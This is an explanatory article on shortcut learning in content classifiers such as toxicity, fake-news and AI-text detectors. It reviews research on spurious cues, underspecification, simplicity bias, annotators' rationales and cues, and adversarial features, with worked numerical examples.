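# Shortcut learning in content classifiers: when detectors agree with human labels but rely on different cues

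## What is shortcut learning in a content classifier, and why does training produce it?

A content classifier, or detector, is a program that assigns a piece of text or an image to a class. Social media platforms use classifiers to find toxic comments, teachers use them to look for essays written by a language model, and AI companies use them to catch dangerous requests to chatbots. Many of these programs agree closely with human labels when their developers test them. Shortcut learning is one reason this agreement can be misleading. A classifier that has learned a shortcut predicts the right labels from some property that happened to accompany them in the data, and it makes mistakes when the property no longer matches the label.

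### Training, testing and thresholds

Developers start with a collection of labeled items. The labels often come from annotators, who read or view each item and decide which class it belongs to. The property that the label should record, such as hatefulness or machine authorship, is the target. The developers randomly split the collection into a larger training set and a smaller test set, also called the held-out set. An algorithm adjusts a model's numerical weights step by step until the model's outputs closely match the labels in the training set. The developers then use the test set to check the model on items it was not trained on.

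The classifier usually outputs a score, say between 0 and 1, and whoever runs it picks a threshold above which an item counts as in the class. The false positive rate is the share of items outside the class that the classifier wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of items in the class that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate but raises the false negative rate. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier scores a random item in the class above a random item outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

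All these figures describe the test set. Because the split was random, the test set resembles the training set, even in ways nobody noticed. The data the classifier is later used on may differ from the training data, and any such difference is called a distribution shift.

### Clever Hans and the definition of a shortcut

In the early 1900s a German horse, Clever Hans, appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that Hans was responding to small involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face that occurred when the taps reached the right number. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not.

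A cue is a property, such as a posture, that a person, an animal or a program can use to decide on an answer. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard definition of shortcuts in machine learning as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions such as real use. The paper reaches this definition by narrowing down the set of all possible rules. Most rules do not fit the training data. Some fit it but fail on held-out items, which is ordinary overfitting. Among the rules that also pass the held-out test, some work on data of a systematically different kind, and the rest are shortcuts.

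In their toy example, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training pictures, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Because all three rules work when the layout stays the same, no test on such pictures could have shown which one the network was using.

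The word "shortcut" can usefully describe either the cue or the rule. Here, it means a cue that predicts the label in the data used to build and test a classifier, but does not reliably predict it where the classifier is used. The same cue can therefore be a shortcut on one platform and a reliable cue on another.

### What a label records

Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". The rule is uncontroversial when the task is to tell stars from moons, but for content classifiers it depends on what the labels record, and there are at least three different cases.

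A label such as "toxic" records the majority judgement of several annotators who read the comment. Agreement with people is therefore close to being the target itself, since no fact about toxicity exists apart from how people take the comment. We can also ask whether the classifier relies on the cues that led the annotators to their judgement.

A label such as "AI-written" records a text's origin, which whoever assembled the data knows without having to read the text. A classifier can therefore match these labels without agreeing with readers, who may not be able to tell which texts came from a language model. It can legitimately use cues that no reader would notice. With such labels, the only valid objection to a cue is that it will stop predicting authorship when the topic, the writer or the model changes.

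Fake news datasets often use a third arrangement, in which nobody judges the individual article and the label is copied from its source. Every article from one outlet counts as fake and every article from another as true, as in the ISOT fake news corpus. A classifier that recognised the outlets by their house style would match every label without any information about whether the claims are true. High agreement in this case shows that the classifier can identify publishers. How much it shows about detecting falsehood depends entirely on how well the outlet predicts whether an article is false.

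### Two rules for the same comments

Suppose a company trains a toxicity classifier on comments, half of which are toxic. Annotators labeled a comment toxic if it attacked someone. Because attacks can be indirect or ironic, the model can tell whether a comment contains one with 90% accuracy, for both toxic and harmless comments. Identity terms (words for religions, ethnic groups or sexual orientations) appear in 95% of the toxic comments and 5% of the harmless ones. A rule that flags every comment containing an identity term is therefore right 95% of the time, on both the training data and the held-out test set.

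The company then installs the classifier on a platform where people discuss their own lives. There, 40% of the harmless comments contain such a term, but everything else is the same.

| Rule | Accuracy in training and testing | False positive rate on the platform | False negative rate on the platform | Accuracy on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag attacks | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Flag identity terms | 95% | 40% | 5% | 77.5% |

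The 77.5% figure is the average of 95% on toxic comments and 60% on harmless ones. It overstates how well the rule would work on a real platform, where far fewer than half of comments are toxic. If one comment in twenty were toxic, the identity-term rule would be right on about 62% of comments, and roughly eight of every nine comments it flagged would be harmless.

If the two cues err independently of each other within each class, a model that uses both will do no better on the training data than a word list. In that data, an identity term multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by 19 (95% over 5%), and its absence divides them by 19. For an attack, the factor is 9. A comment with an identity term and no attack then has odds of 19 to 9, a probability of 68%, and a classifier with its threshold at 0.5 flags it. A comment with an attack and no identity term has a probability of 32% and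 passes. The best possible decisions on the training data therefore follow the identity term whenever the cues conflict, so even a model that has learned perfectly what an attack is will make the same decisions as a word list. Raising the threshold to 0.7, so that only comments with both cues get flagged, would raise accuracy on the platform to about 91%. But it would lower accuracy on the company's own test from 95% to 92.5%, so the company would have no reason to do it.

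### Why the training objective is indifferent to the intended cue

The example is an instance of something that can be stated in general. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure as the choice of a predictor f that approximately minimises the risk

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

where X is an item, Y its label, ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer, and E the average over the distribution P from which the training items come. The expression contains the decision and the label. It contains no term for the cue that led to the decision, and so two rules with the same pattern of hits and misses have the same risk, whatever they respond to.

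If the penalty simply counts errors, the comparison between two rules takes a plain form. Call the annotators' rule a and the shortcut rule s. Where both give the same verdict they are right or wrong together, and these items cancel. What remains is

R(a) − R(s) = P(s right, a wrong) − P(a right, s wrong).

In the example's training data, only the identity-term rule is right on 9.5% of comments and only the attack rule is right on 4.5%, so the identity-term rule leads by five points. On the platform, the shares are 7.75% and 20.25%, so the attack rule leads by 12.5 points. Only the first pair of numbers affects training. If the two rules never disagree on items drawn from P, their difference in accuracy is exactly zero, and more items from P will not change it. The held-out test does not help either, because it estimates the same difference on P.

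D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure that can result. In a structural failure, the shortcut predicts the training labels better than a good rule would, so any successful training will pick it up. The identity-term example is a structural failure. So is their medical example, a skin cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks reflected the doctors' judgement, some of which may have rested on information missing from the photograph, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. In the second kind of failure, a good rule and a bad one would score equally well, so the data doesn't determine which one the model learns. Understanding a structural failure requires looking at how the data was produced, while the training procedure matters more for the second kind.

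### How the data come to contain shortcuts

Some shortcuts come from correlations that already exist in the world. Cows mostly stand on grass, so photographs of cows mostly show grass, and Geirhos and colleagues cite networks that failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Other shortcuts arise when items of different classes come from different places. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scans, and could guess fairly well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

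Text collections have the same weakness. Toxic comments are rare, so anyone who needs thousands of them will search where they are common and bring in the topics and vocabulary of those places. Identity terms in real toxicity data are the best-known example. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of beer reviews in which professional critics write formally and rate severely, so formal prose predicts a low rating. Collecting more data from the same places does not remove such a pattern, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that even very large and varied datasets contain systematic biases.

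In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that classifiers relied more on a shortcut when it matched the correct label more often in training. They drew handwritten digits with a different texture for each of the ten digits, and varied how often the texture matched the digit. They trained simple classifiers on features from ten different image representations, then tested them on new pictures with the same relationship between texture and digit as in training, and on pictures where the two conflicted. When the texture matched the digit no more often than chance, accuracy was 62% on the first test and 59% on the second. When it matched three times in four, accuracy was 91% and 38%. When it always matched, accuracy was 98.7% and 0.5%, and the classifiers chose the digit associated with the texture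 in 97.5% of the conflicting pictures. A developer who watched only the first test would have seen steady improvement while reliance on texture gradually grew. The textures were artificial, and a perfect match is rarer in collected text, though the source labels of fake news corpora can come close.

Annotation and data generation also add regularities. People who write examples to order, for instance, fall into habits. Geirhos and colleagues report that in one collection of arguments, the presence of the word "not" was enough for the language model BERT to pick the right line of argument more often than chance. After other researchers removed such regularities, BERT's performance dropped to chance. In datasets for natural language inference, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, sentences that do follow tend to share many words with the sentence they follow from,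 so a classifier can use word overlap as a cue.

In synthetic data, shortcuts can come from the model that generates the text rather than from annotators. If a developer has a language model write the toxic examples with one prompt and the harmless ones with another, any consistent difference in style between the two batches predicts the label perfectly. Zhou and colleagues deliberately created a similar shortcut. They used Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, to rewrite short texts in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, and made the choice of author correlate with the emotion the classifier had to recognise. BERT reached 74% accuracy on test texts with the same correlation and 19% when they reversed it. Inserting the word "honestly" more often into texts with some emotions than with others had a larger effect, with accuracy falling from 91% to 20% when they reversed the correlation.

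In the same study, Zhou and colleagues further trained larger language models on the doctored texts. These models generally lost less performance than BERT. They did well when the planted cue was a sentence naming a country or city, which misled BERT even when the place names were absent from its training data. But all of them did better on the matched texts than on the reversed ones, and newer models were not consistently more robust. In one test, the team paired comments on how a beer feels in the mouth with comments on its smell that carried the same rating. When the pairing changed, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model fell from 0.67 to 0.44 on macro F1 (a measure that averages performance over the classes), while the older 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better model may detect subtler patterns, whether or not they are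 useful. The tasks were sentiment and emotion, the cues were planted at full strength, and the models are several generations old, so the sizes of these drops are weak evidence of how much a current moderation system would lose.

### The bias towards easy cues

In the cases so far, the shortcut has predicted the training labels at least as well as the intended cue. Neural networks can also learn to rely on a cue that predicts the labels less well, because it is easier to use. This reflects a general tendency called simplicity bias. Standard training by gradient descent (small repeated adjustments of the weights in the direction that reduces error) tends to find simple functions before complicated ones, and often stops before it reaches the complicated ones.

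Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, showed that networks can rely on a simple, imperfect cue and ignore more complex cues that predict the class perfectly. They defined simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates two classes, with fewer pieces being simpler. Each item in their synthetic data was a list of 50 numbers. A single cut on the first number predicted the class with 95% accuracy. Each of the other 49 numbers predicted it perfectly, but the classes alternated in seven bands along the scale, so a model had to make six cuts. Networks trained without the first number learned the banded pattern and reached 100% accuracy on new items. Networks trained with it stopped at about 95%. When the team shuffled that number among the test items, accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level, so these networks had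 learned nothing usable from the 49 perfect cues.

In a second experiment, each picture showed a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or a truck, and the digit and the photograph always indicated the same class. One of the networks could sort the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. After the networks were trained on the combined pictures, randomly swapping the photographs made no difference to any of them.

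The transfer to content classifiers is tempting. Whether a comment contains a certain word takes one look. Whether it attacks someone depends on who is speaking, to whom, and whether the speaker means it. Text offers many such quick routes, and *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026)

 lists several: particular words, sentence templates, style, topic. The theory in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* also finds simplicity bias in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Still, the data of Shah and colleagues were built to separate the simple from the complex, and their networks were small or trained from scratch. A model that has already read a great deal of text may find an insult about as easy to recognise as a word.

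In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023), Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues measured how models trade off a cue's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, against its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. In their synthetic data, the intended cue was right 90% of the time, and they made a less reliable cue more available by enlarging its numerical range. When the range was large enough, networks relied on the less reliable cue more than an ideal classifier would. Linear models showed almost no such bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it, and deeper networks were more biased. Size affected availability in images. A standard image network favoured the larger of two coloured shapes even when the smaller one predicted the label better.

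Outside such constructions, availability is hard to define. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists competing proposals, including cues that vary slowly across the input, cues that a linear model can read off an untrained network, and cues with a short description, and describes availability as difficult to quantify beyond toy data. Calling a cue available merely because the network used it would be circular. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) partly addresses this problem with a measure computed separately from the network's predictions. In real image datasets, the labels that networks had in effect learned scored higher on that measure than the true labels did.

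Simplicity bias does not always do harm. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as the search for the shortest description of the labels. With N training items, a rule p costs

L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, and D(p) the extra bits per item that its imperfect predictions cost. A simple rule has a low fixed cost, and an accurate one has a low cost per item. Reverse the earlier example, so that attacks predict the label with 95% accuracy and identity terms with 90%. The attack rule then saves about 0.18 bits per comment. If it takes 10,000 more bits to describe, it becomes the cheaper rule at around 55,000 comments, and below that number the learner does better with the identity terms. In the original example the identity-term rule is both simpler and more accurate, and no quantity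 of similar data would make the attack rule cheaper.

The formula also implies that very large datasets can lead a learner to use complicated cues peculiar to the data's sources, which it would have ignored with fewer items. Marty and colleagues tested both effects on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and the networks changed cues as the theory predicted. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports consistent results for fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that links images with text. In some tasks, versions with a stronger simplicity bias performed better on shifted data. A preference for simple rules helps a model avoid complicated shortcuts, though it makes the model more likely to learn simple ones.

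### Many rules with the same score

The data and the bias of training together often don't determine which predictor training will produce. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with nearly the same risk on held-out data. If these predictors behave differently under a distribution shift, the procedure cannot pick the ones that will perform well after the shift, because it compares them only by held-out risk, which is nearly the same for all of them.

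To show this for text, they trained BERT from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the arbitrary starting values and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned each copy (trained it further for a particular task) 20 times. On one task, deciding whom a pronoun refers to, the models' accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5%. The correlation between a model's leaning towards "he" or "she" for an occupation and the actual share of women in that occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. On another task, judging whether two sentences mean the same, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Task performance was a poor predictor of which models relied on gender most. The shortcut was not necessary for accuracy, and a developer with a suitable test could have chosen a model that used it less.

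Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, looked for the same thing in toxicity classifiers. They repeated the fine-tuning of a widely used classifier 40 times with different random seeds and kept the 35 versions whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from the original's. Across four datasets of toxic and harmless sentences, 34.2% of the sentences were labelled toxic by at least one version and harmless by at least one other. For 18 versions of a second classifier, the share was 23.9%, and these conflicts were more than twice as common on racist speech as on misogynist or misandrist speech.

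Gomez and colleagues compare the models to judges who flip coins, but that overstates how often they conflict. A sentence counts as contested if even one of the 35 models classifies it differently from the rest, so the share of contested sentences can only grow as models are added. Two versions picked at random disagreed on 8.4% of sentences for the first classifier and 6.9% for the second, and the typical split on a contested sentence was about 14% to 86%. Even so, the classification of a good deal of speech depends on the random seed. Human disagreement can't account for all of these conflicts, because although they were more common on sentences that had divided the annotators, they also occurred on sentences where every annotator had agreed. The study did not examine which cues the versions used. Some of the conflicts may come from models that rely on different words, and others from sentences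 that score so close to the threshold that a tiny random difference changes the label, even though every model uses the same cues.

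## Which cues do human annotators use, and are they the right standard?

Expecting a classifier to use the same cues as human annotators, as well as match their labels, assumes that researchers can find out which cues annotators use and that those cues are good ones. The expectation seems natural because a label such as "toxic" records the annotators' judgement, which gives researchers a reason to distrust a classifier that relies on words the annotators ignored.

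### How researchers record human cues

To find out which cues annotators use, researchers usually ask them to highlight the words that justify their label, which are called a rationale. What people highlight depends on the instructions. For *Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection with Moral Rationales* (2026), annotators of Instagram comments had to mark the smallest set of words that conveyed the meaning behind the label. An annotator following this rule may mark one insult and leave a second unmarked, even if both influenced her.

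Guidance also affects how much annotators agree. Rehman, Kasu and colleagues (2026), in *X-MuTeST*, had three annotators per language mark the hateful words in Hindi, Telugu and English posts. Agreement in the early rounds was between 61% and 80%. After more guidance sessions, the annotators repeated the task, and overall agreement rose to between 81 and 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The later annotations are cleaner, but some of the added agreement may come from the guidance rather than from what people noticed when they first read a post.

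Written explanations can record reasons that highlighting individual words cannot. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) collected judgements on whether a text or a picture supports a statement. In one example, the annotator's reason was that nothing in the evidence established a girl's age, so there was no word to highlight.

Highlights and explanations are accounts that people give afterwards, and people don't always know why they decided as they did. Eye tracking avoids this problem. *Eyes Don't Lie* (Alacam, Hoeken and Zarrieß, 2024) found that how long annotators looked at parts of a text, and how often their gaze settled, correlated with how hateful they rated it. Alacam and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Subjectivity and Uncertainty for Hate Speech Annotation and Modeling using Gaze*, add that gaze patterns give some indication of when an annotator is uncertain. But people look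 at many words that don't affect their decision. *Evaluating Webcam-based Gaze Data as an Alternative for Human Rationale Annotations* (2024) compared gaze with marked answers in a task where readers had to find the answer to a question, and the English texts averaged 97 words or word parts while the answers averaged fewer than three.

The most direct way to find out which cues annotators use is to change what they see and check whether their labels change. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), crowd workers labeled comments as hate, counter-hate (opposing someone else's hate) or neutral, either with or without seeing the comment being answered. Of the comments labeled counter-hate when workers could see the earlier comment, only 26% got the same label when they could not, while 55% were labeled neutral and 19% hate. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, since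 crowd workers disagree even about identical text. Still, for many replies the cue that determined the label was in the earlier comment, so highlighting parts of the reply could not have captured it.

### Comparing a classifier's words with people's words

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first large hate speech dataset with rationales. The researchers used lists of offensive words to find 20,148 posts on Twitter and on Gab, a social network with little moderation. Three crowd workers labeled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided the label. If that label was hateful or offensive, two or three workers then highlighted the words that could justify it. They highlighted between five and six words on average, in posts of about 23 words. The researchers tried to have the original annotators do the highlighting but did not always succeed,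 so some rationales come from workers justifying a label someone else had chosen.

To find out which words a classifier relied on, the team computed attributions, which are estimates of how much each word contributed to the classifier's score. They used the network's attention weights, which control how strongly it draws on each word, and, separately, a method called LIME. They then measured plausibility, the overlap between the highest-scoring words and the words annotators had highlighted. Plausibility does not establish whether the attributions are faithful to the classifier.

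One of their measures compares stretches of text. It divides the number of words that two stretches share by the number of words they cover together, and counts a match only if the result is above 0.5. Another measure compares individual words. Suppose an annotator highlights a four-word phrase and the classifier picks out two neighboring words from it. The stretches share two words and together cover four, so the result is exactly 0.5 and doesn't count as a match. Under the word-level measure, 100% of the classifier's words are correct and it has found 50% of the phrase. The F1 score, an average of these two rates that leans towards the lower one, is 0.67.

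The most accurate classifiers did badly on the stricter measure. BERT classified 69% of posts correctly, compared with 63% and 60% for two older kinds of network. But with LIME attributions, its F1 score for matching the stretches of text that annotators highlighted was 0.12, while the older networks scored 0.17 and 0.16. Mathew and colleagues conclude that a slightly less accurate model with more plausible explanations may sometimes be preferable.

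Their results support a weaker claim than the common reading that accurate classifiers ignore the words people rely on. BERT's word-level overlap with the annotators was 0.47, compared with 0.39 and 0.36 for the older networks. Scores also depended on the attribution method. One network trained on the rationales scored 0.51 on individual words with attention weights and 0.41 with LIME, although its decisions were the same. The annotators often chose obvious words. The three most common content words in their rationales for hate speech appear in 30% of all the hateful posts, which is unsurprising because the posts were collected using word lists. A keyword filter could have matched many of these rationales without using the posts' meaning.

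### The same label for different reasons

A low overlap score is hard to interpret without knowing how well two people would match each other. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports agreement between annotators using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. For HateXplain, alpha is 0.42 for the labels (Mathew and colleagues gave 0.46) and 0.49 for the rationales. In a Portuguese collection of about 7,000 comments, where two experts chose only between offensive and not offensive, it is 0.75 for the labels and 0.62 for the rationales.

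Annotators who choose the same label may still highlight different words. The standard usually includes only the words that most of them marked. This excludes a word that one annotator in three found decisive, so a classifier that relies on it loses points for using a cue that a person also used. Muscato and colleagues recommend giving each word a graded score that reflects how many annotators chose it.

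Annotators also choose the same label for different reasons in tasks less charged than hate speech. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) looked at the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and sorted annotators' written explanations by type of reasoning. Two annotators who reasoned in the same way were likely to choose the same label, but a shared label was weaker evidence that they had reasoned in the same way. People can also give the same reason and choose different labels. In another case from *In the Eye of the Beholder*, an annotator's explanations for a text and for a picture both depended on whether the scene could be in Colorado, but the label was "neutral" for the text and "contradiction" for the picture.

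*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) argues that these differences between annotators are partly habits, not just carelessness that averaging would remove. In a dataset with four annotators, each used the three available labels in different proportions, and the paper treats individual styles of labeling and explaining as something a model can learn. If that is right, an average rationale may not describe how any actual annotator decides. It would be fairer to test whether a toxicity classifier relies on words that none of the annotators marked.

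### Beliefs and snap judgements

Agreement among annotators may depend on who they are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist 15 posts were, then answer questions about their own attitudes. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, five used African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swear words that did not refer to any group.

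Raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate the posts against Black people as less racist (r = −0.57). Differences in belief accounted for about a third of the variation between raters. Raters who thought hate speech harmful gave higher ratings, and those who valued the freedom to say offensive things gave lower ones.

The effects for dialect were much smaller, although the paper's summary mentions them alongside the larger ones. The correlation between raters' racist beliefs and their racism ratings for posts in African American English was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. No attitude predicted how offensive people found these posts, and Black and white raters did not differ significantly. In a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservative raters found posts in the dialect somewhat more offensive and more racist, but some of those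 posts also contained vulgar words or slurs.

These results show that a toxicity label depends partly on who the annotators were. They do not show that annotators took shortcuts, because a rater who sees no racism in a prejudiced post may have read it carefully and hold a different view of what racism is. Sap and colleagues also ran a small check on Perspective API, a widely used toxicity scorer. For posts against Black people, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people low in them, a difference just short of statistical significance.

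*BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence of shortcuts. The researchers asked 454 crowd workers to act as content moderators and choose one of four actions, from allowing a post to blocking it. Of the 30 posts, ten were easy. Ten were subtly toxic, such as one telling a woman to let one of the boys carry something heavy, and ten were harmless but looked toxic, for instance because they contained swearing. All 20 hard posts came from a set that a toxicity classifier had misclassified.

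Without help, the workers chose the right action for 85% of the easy posts, 44% of the subtly toxic ones and 56% of the harmless ones that looked toxic. When they could read an expert's short explanation of what a post implied, accuracy rose to 51% on the subtly toxic posts and 64% on the harmless ones that looked toxic, but hardly changed on the easy posts. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations make moderators think more slowly and rely less on mental shortcuts.

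A correct explanation also nearly gives away the answer. Other workers saw only the name of the group that a post targeted. They took about four seconds longer per post than workers without help, whose median was 10.6 seconds, but were no more accurate overall. Wrong explanations made workers less accurate. For example, a language model described a joke about people in Alabama marrying their relatives as a harmless joke about websites. Accuracy on that post was 40%, compared with 55% among workers who saw no explanation.

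In the study, people and a classifier had difficulty with the same posts, as one would expect if both relied too heavily on surface words. However, the study did not measure which words the workers relied on, and subtle posts may simply be hard. If the workers did rely too heavily on surface words, labels from hurried annotators would train a classifier to use the same shortcut. The classifier would then agree with the annotators on the labels, and probably on the highlighted words too, so comparing it with their judgements would not reveal the problem.

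### Wrong rules and better ones for spotting AI text

Researchers can check the cues people use to identify AI-written text against each text's true origin. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, ran six experiments in which 4,600 participants read personal profiles for job applications, dating and holiday rentals. GPT-2 and GPT-3 had written about half of the profiles in the three main experiments. Participants identified the source with 50% to 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. Neither money for correct answers nor immediate feedback improved their accuracy.

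To check the reasons participants gave, the team measured properties of the profiles and calculated how each was related to people's guesses and to the truth. Another 1,300 crowd workers helped measure properties such as repetition.

| Property of the profile | Change in the odds that people judged it AI-written | Change in the odds that it was AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
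| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| Words about family | −9% | no clear change |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | no clear change |

Some of the cues were useful and others were misleading. Labeling a profile AI-written whenever at least one in three raters had found it repetitive or nonsensical would have been right 58.8% of the time. According to Jakesch and colleagues, the misleading cues cancelled out this advantage.

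People shared these wrong rules only loosely, with agreement between participants at 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team could still exploit the rules by training classifiers to predict which profiles people would take for human, then using them to select AI-written ones. Participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written.

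Experience with language models seems to make people much better at recognizing AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, collected 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had language models write 150 more with the same titles. On the first 60 articles, four people who rarely used language models, or never used them for writing, caught 57% of the AI-written articles and mislabeled about 52% of the human-written ones as AI. Five people who often used such models for writing caught 93% and mislabeled 3% or 4%. These five then judged all 300 articles, and their majority vote made one error, labeling an AI-written article as human.

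Every annotator explained each decision in a paragraph. The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy or unusual word, took a neutral tone as a sign of AI, and believed that people write more grammatically than machines. Jakesch and colleagues had found some of the same mistakes. The experienced readers looked for words that the models overused, such as "crucial" and "testament", as well as formulaic sentences, vaguely optimistic endings, and a lack of originality. They also noticed that human reporters use "says" repeatedly, while the models tend to write "notes" or "explains".

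The group had only five people, and the team recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had done almost perfectly. The vote also hid large individual failures. One expert relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary but had never used Claude, a model from Anthropic. This expert had caught 97% of the articles by OpenAI's GPT-4o and mislabeled no human-written ones, but in the test with Claude's articles caught 80% and mislabeled 30% of the human-written ones. Another expert, who put too much weight on signs of informality, caught only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model, and none of those that the same model had written to sound more human.

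The experts' cues were therefore shortcuts too, reliable for familiar models and less reliable for others. The group did so well because its members relied on different cues. All the models in the study date from 2024, so some of the words on the experts' lists may no longer be useful.

### When is a different cue a fault?

If human cues vary between people and are sometimes wrong, using different cues is not in itself a flaw in a classifier. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed how researchers decide that a correlation is bad to use. They found four kinds of objection and showed how all of them could apply to a pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token in X-rays: the token has nothing to do with the lungs, it will cause errors at other hospitals, no doctor would use it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt a patient.

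Either objection can hold without the other, though people often raise them together. Bell and Wang note that the brightness of the night and the range of the tides both depend on the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but someone could predict the tides fairly well by measuring moonlight.

The best-known case for cues that people do not use comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. It concerns adversarial examples, pictures with changes too small for people to notice that nevertheless make a classifier give the wrong answer. Many researchers had treated these as malfunctions. Ilyas and colleagues argued that the changes alter real but fragile patterns in the pictures. With labels y of +1 or −1, they call a feature f useful if

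E[y · f(x)] > 0,

so that it points towards the right label on average. It is robust if it still does so after an opponent has made the worst small change δ to each picture:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature that meets the first condition but not the second is useful but not robust.

To show that such features matter, the team picked a random new class for each of a set of ordinary photographs, changed the photograph very slightly until an existing classifier assigned it to that class, and labeled it accordingly. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabeled, since a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". The team trained a new network on this set and tested it on normal photographs with the correct labels. Its accuracy was 63.3% on CIFAR-10 (which has ten classes, so guessing would give 10%) and 87.9% on a restricted version of the larger ImageNet collection.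 Networks trained on the original photographs reached 95.3% and 96.6%.

The new network could have learned very little from what people see in the pictures, since that no longer matched the labels. The tiny changes might have added some visible information about the new class, so the team also ran a stricter version. They always moved a given class to the same wrong class, so that anything visible would teach the network the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7% and 64.4%. Patterns that people cannot see must therefore help to predict what is in ordinary photographs.

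Later work qualifies this argument. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that do not use these fragile patterns and look more like blind spots of one network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that the fragile patterns are closely entangled with the robust ones and may be easier to interpret than they seem. Patterns that predict well may also not predict reliably. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on photographs from the same collections, and a network relying on a shortcut would pass that test too. By definition, an opponent can reverse the fragile patterns with changes nobody notices, which is a serious weakness in a moderation system that people are trying to evade.

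In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) considers whether to trust such features. He points out that some birds see colors people cannot, and that these colors may explain a mating display that looks dull to us. A pattern we cannot see can be as real as one we can, but it can also be an artifact, like a lens flare, which indicates where the light is coming from but is produced by the camera. Whether we should use an artifact depends on what we want it for.

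These arguments suggest that relying on a cue is a fault in a content classifier if the cue is a shortcut, whose link to the target breaks in use, or if it is an unacceptable basis for the decision, however well it predicts. Differing from the cues humans use is neither necessary nor sufficient for either condition, but it is a good reason to check.

Suppose a school's detector for AI-written essays relies on a pattern in the spacing of common words that no teacher would notice. The pattern appears in 80% of AI-written essays and 4% of students' own, so finding it multiplies the odds of AI authorship by 20. If that ratio holds at the school, the pattern is a legitimate cue even though teachers don't use it. If students then switch to a new language model that produces the pattern in only 10% of its essays, the factor drops to 2.5, and relying on the pattern becomes a fault because it is now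 much weaker evidence of authorship. The same test applies to human cues, and AI vocabulary failed it when the expert relied on it to judge the articles by Claude.

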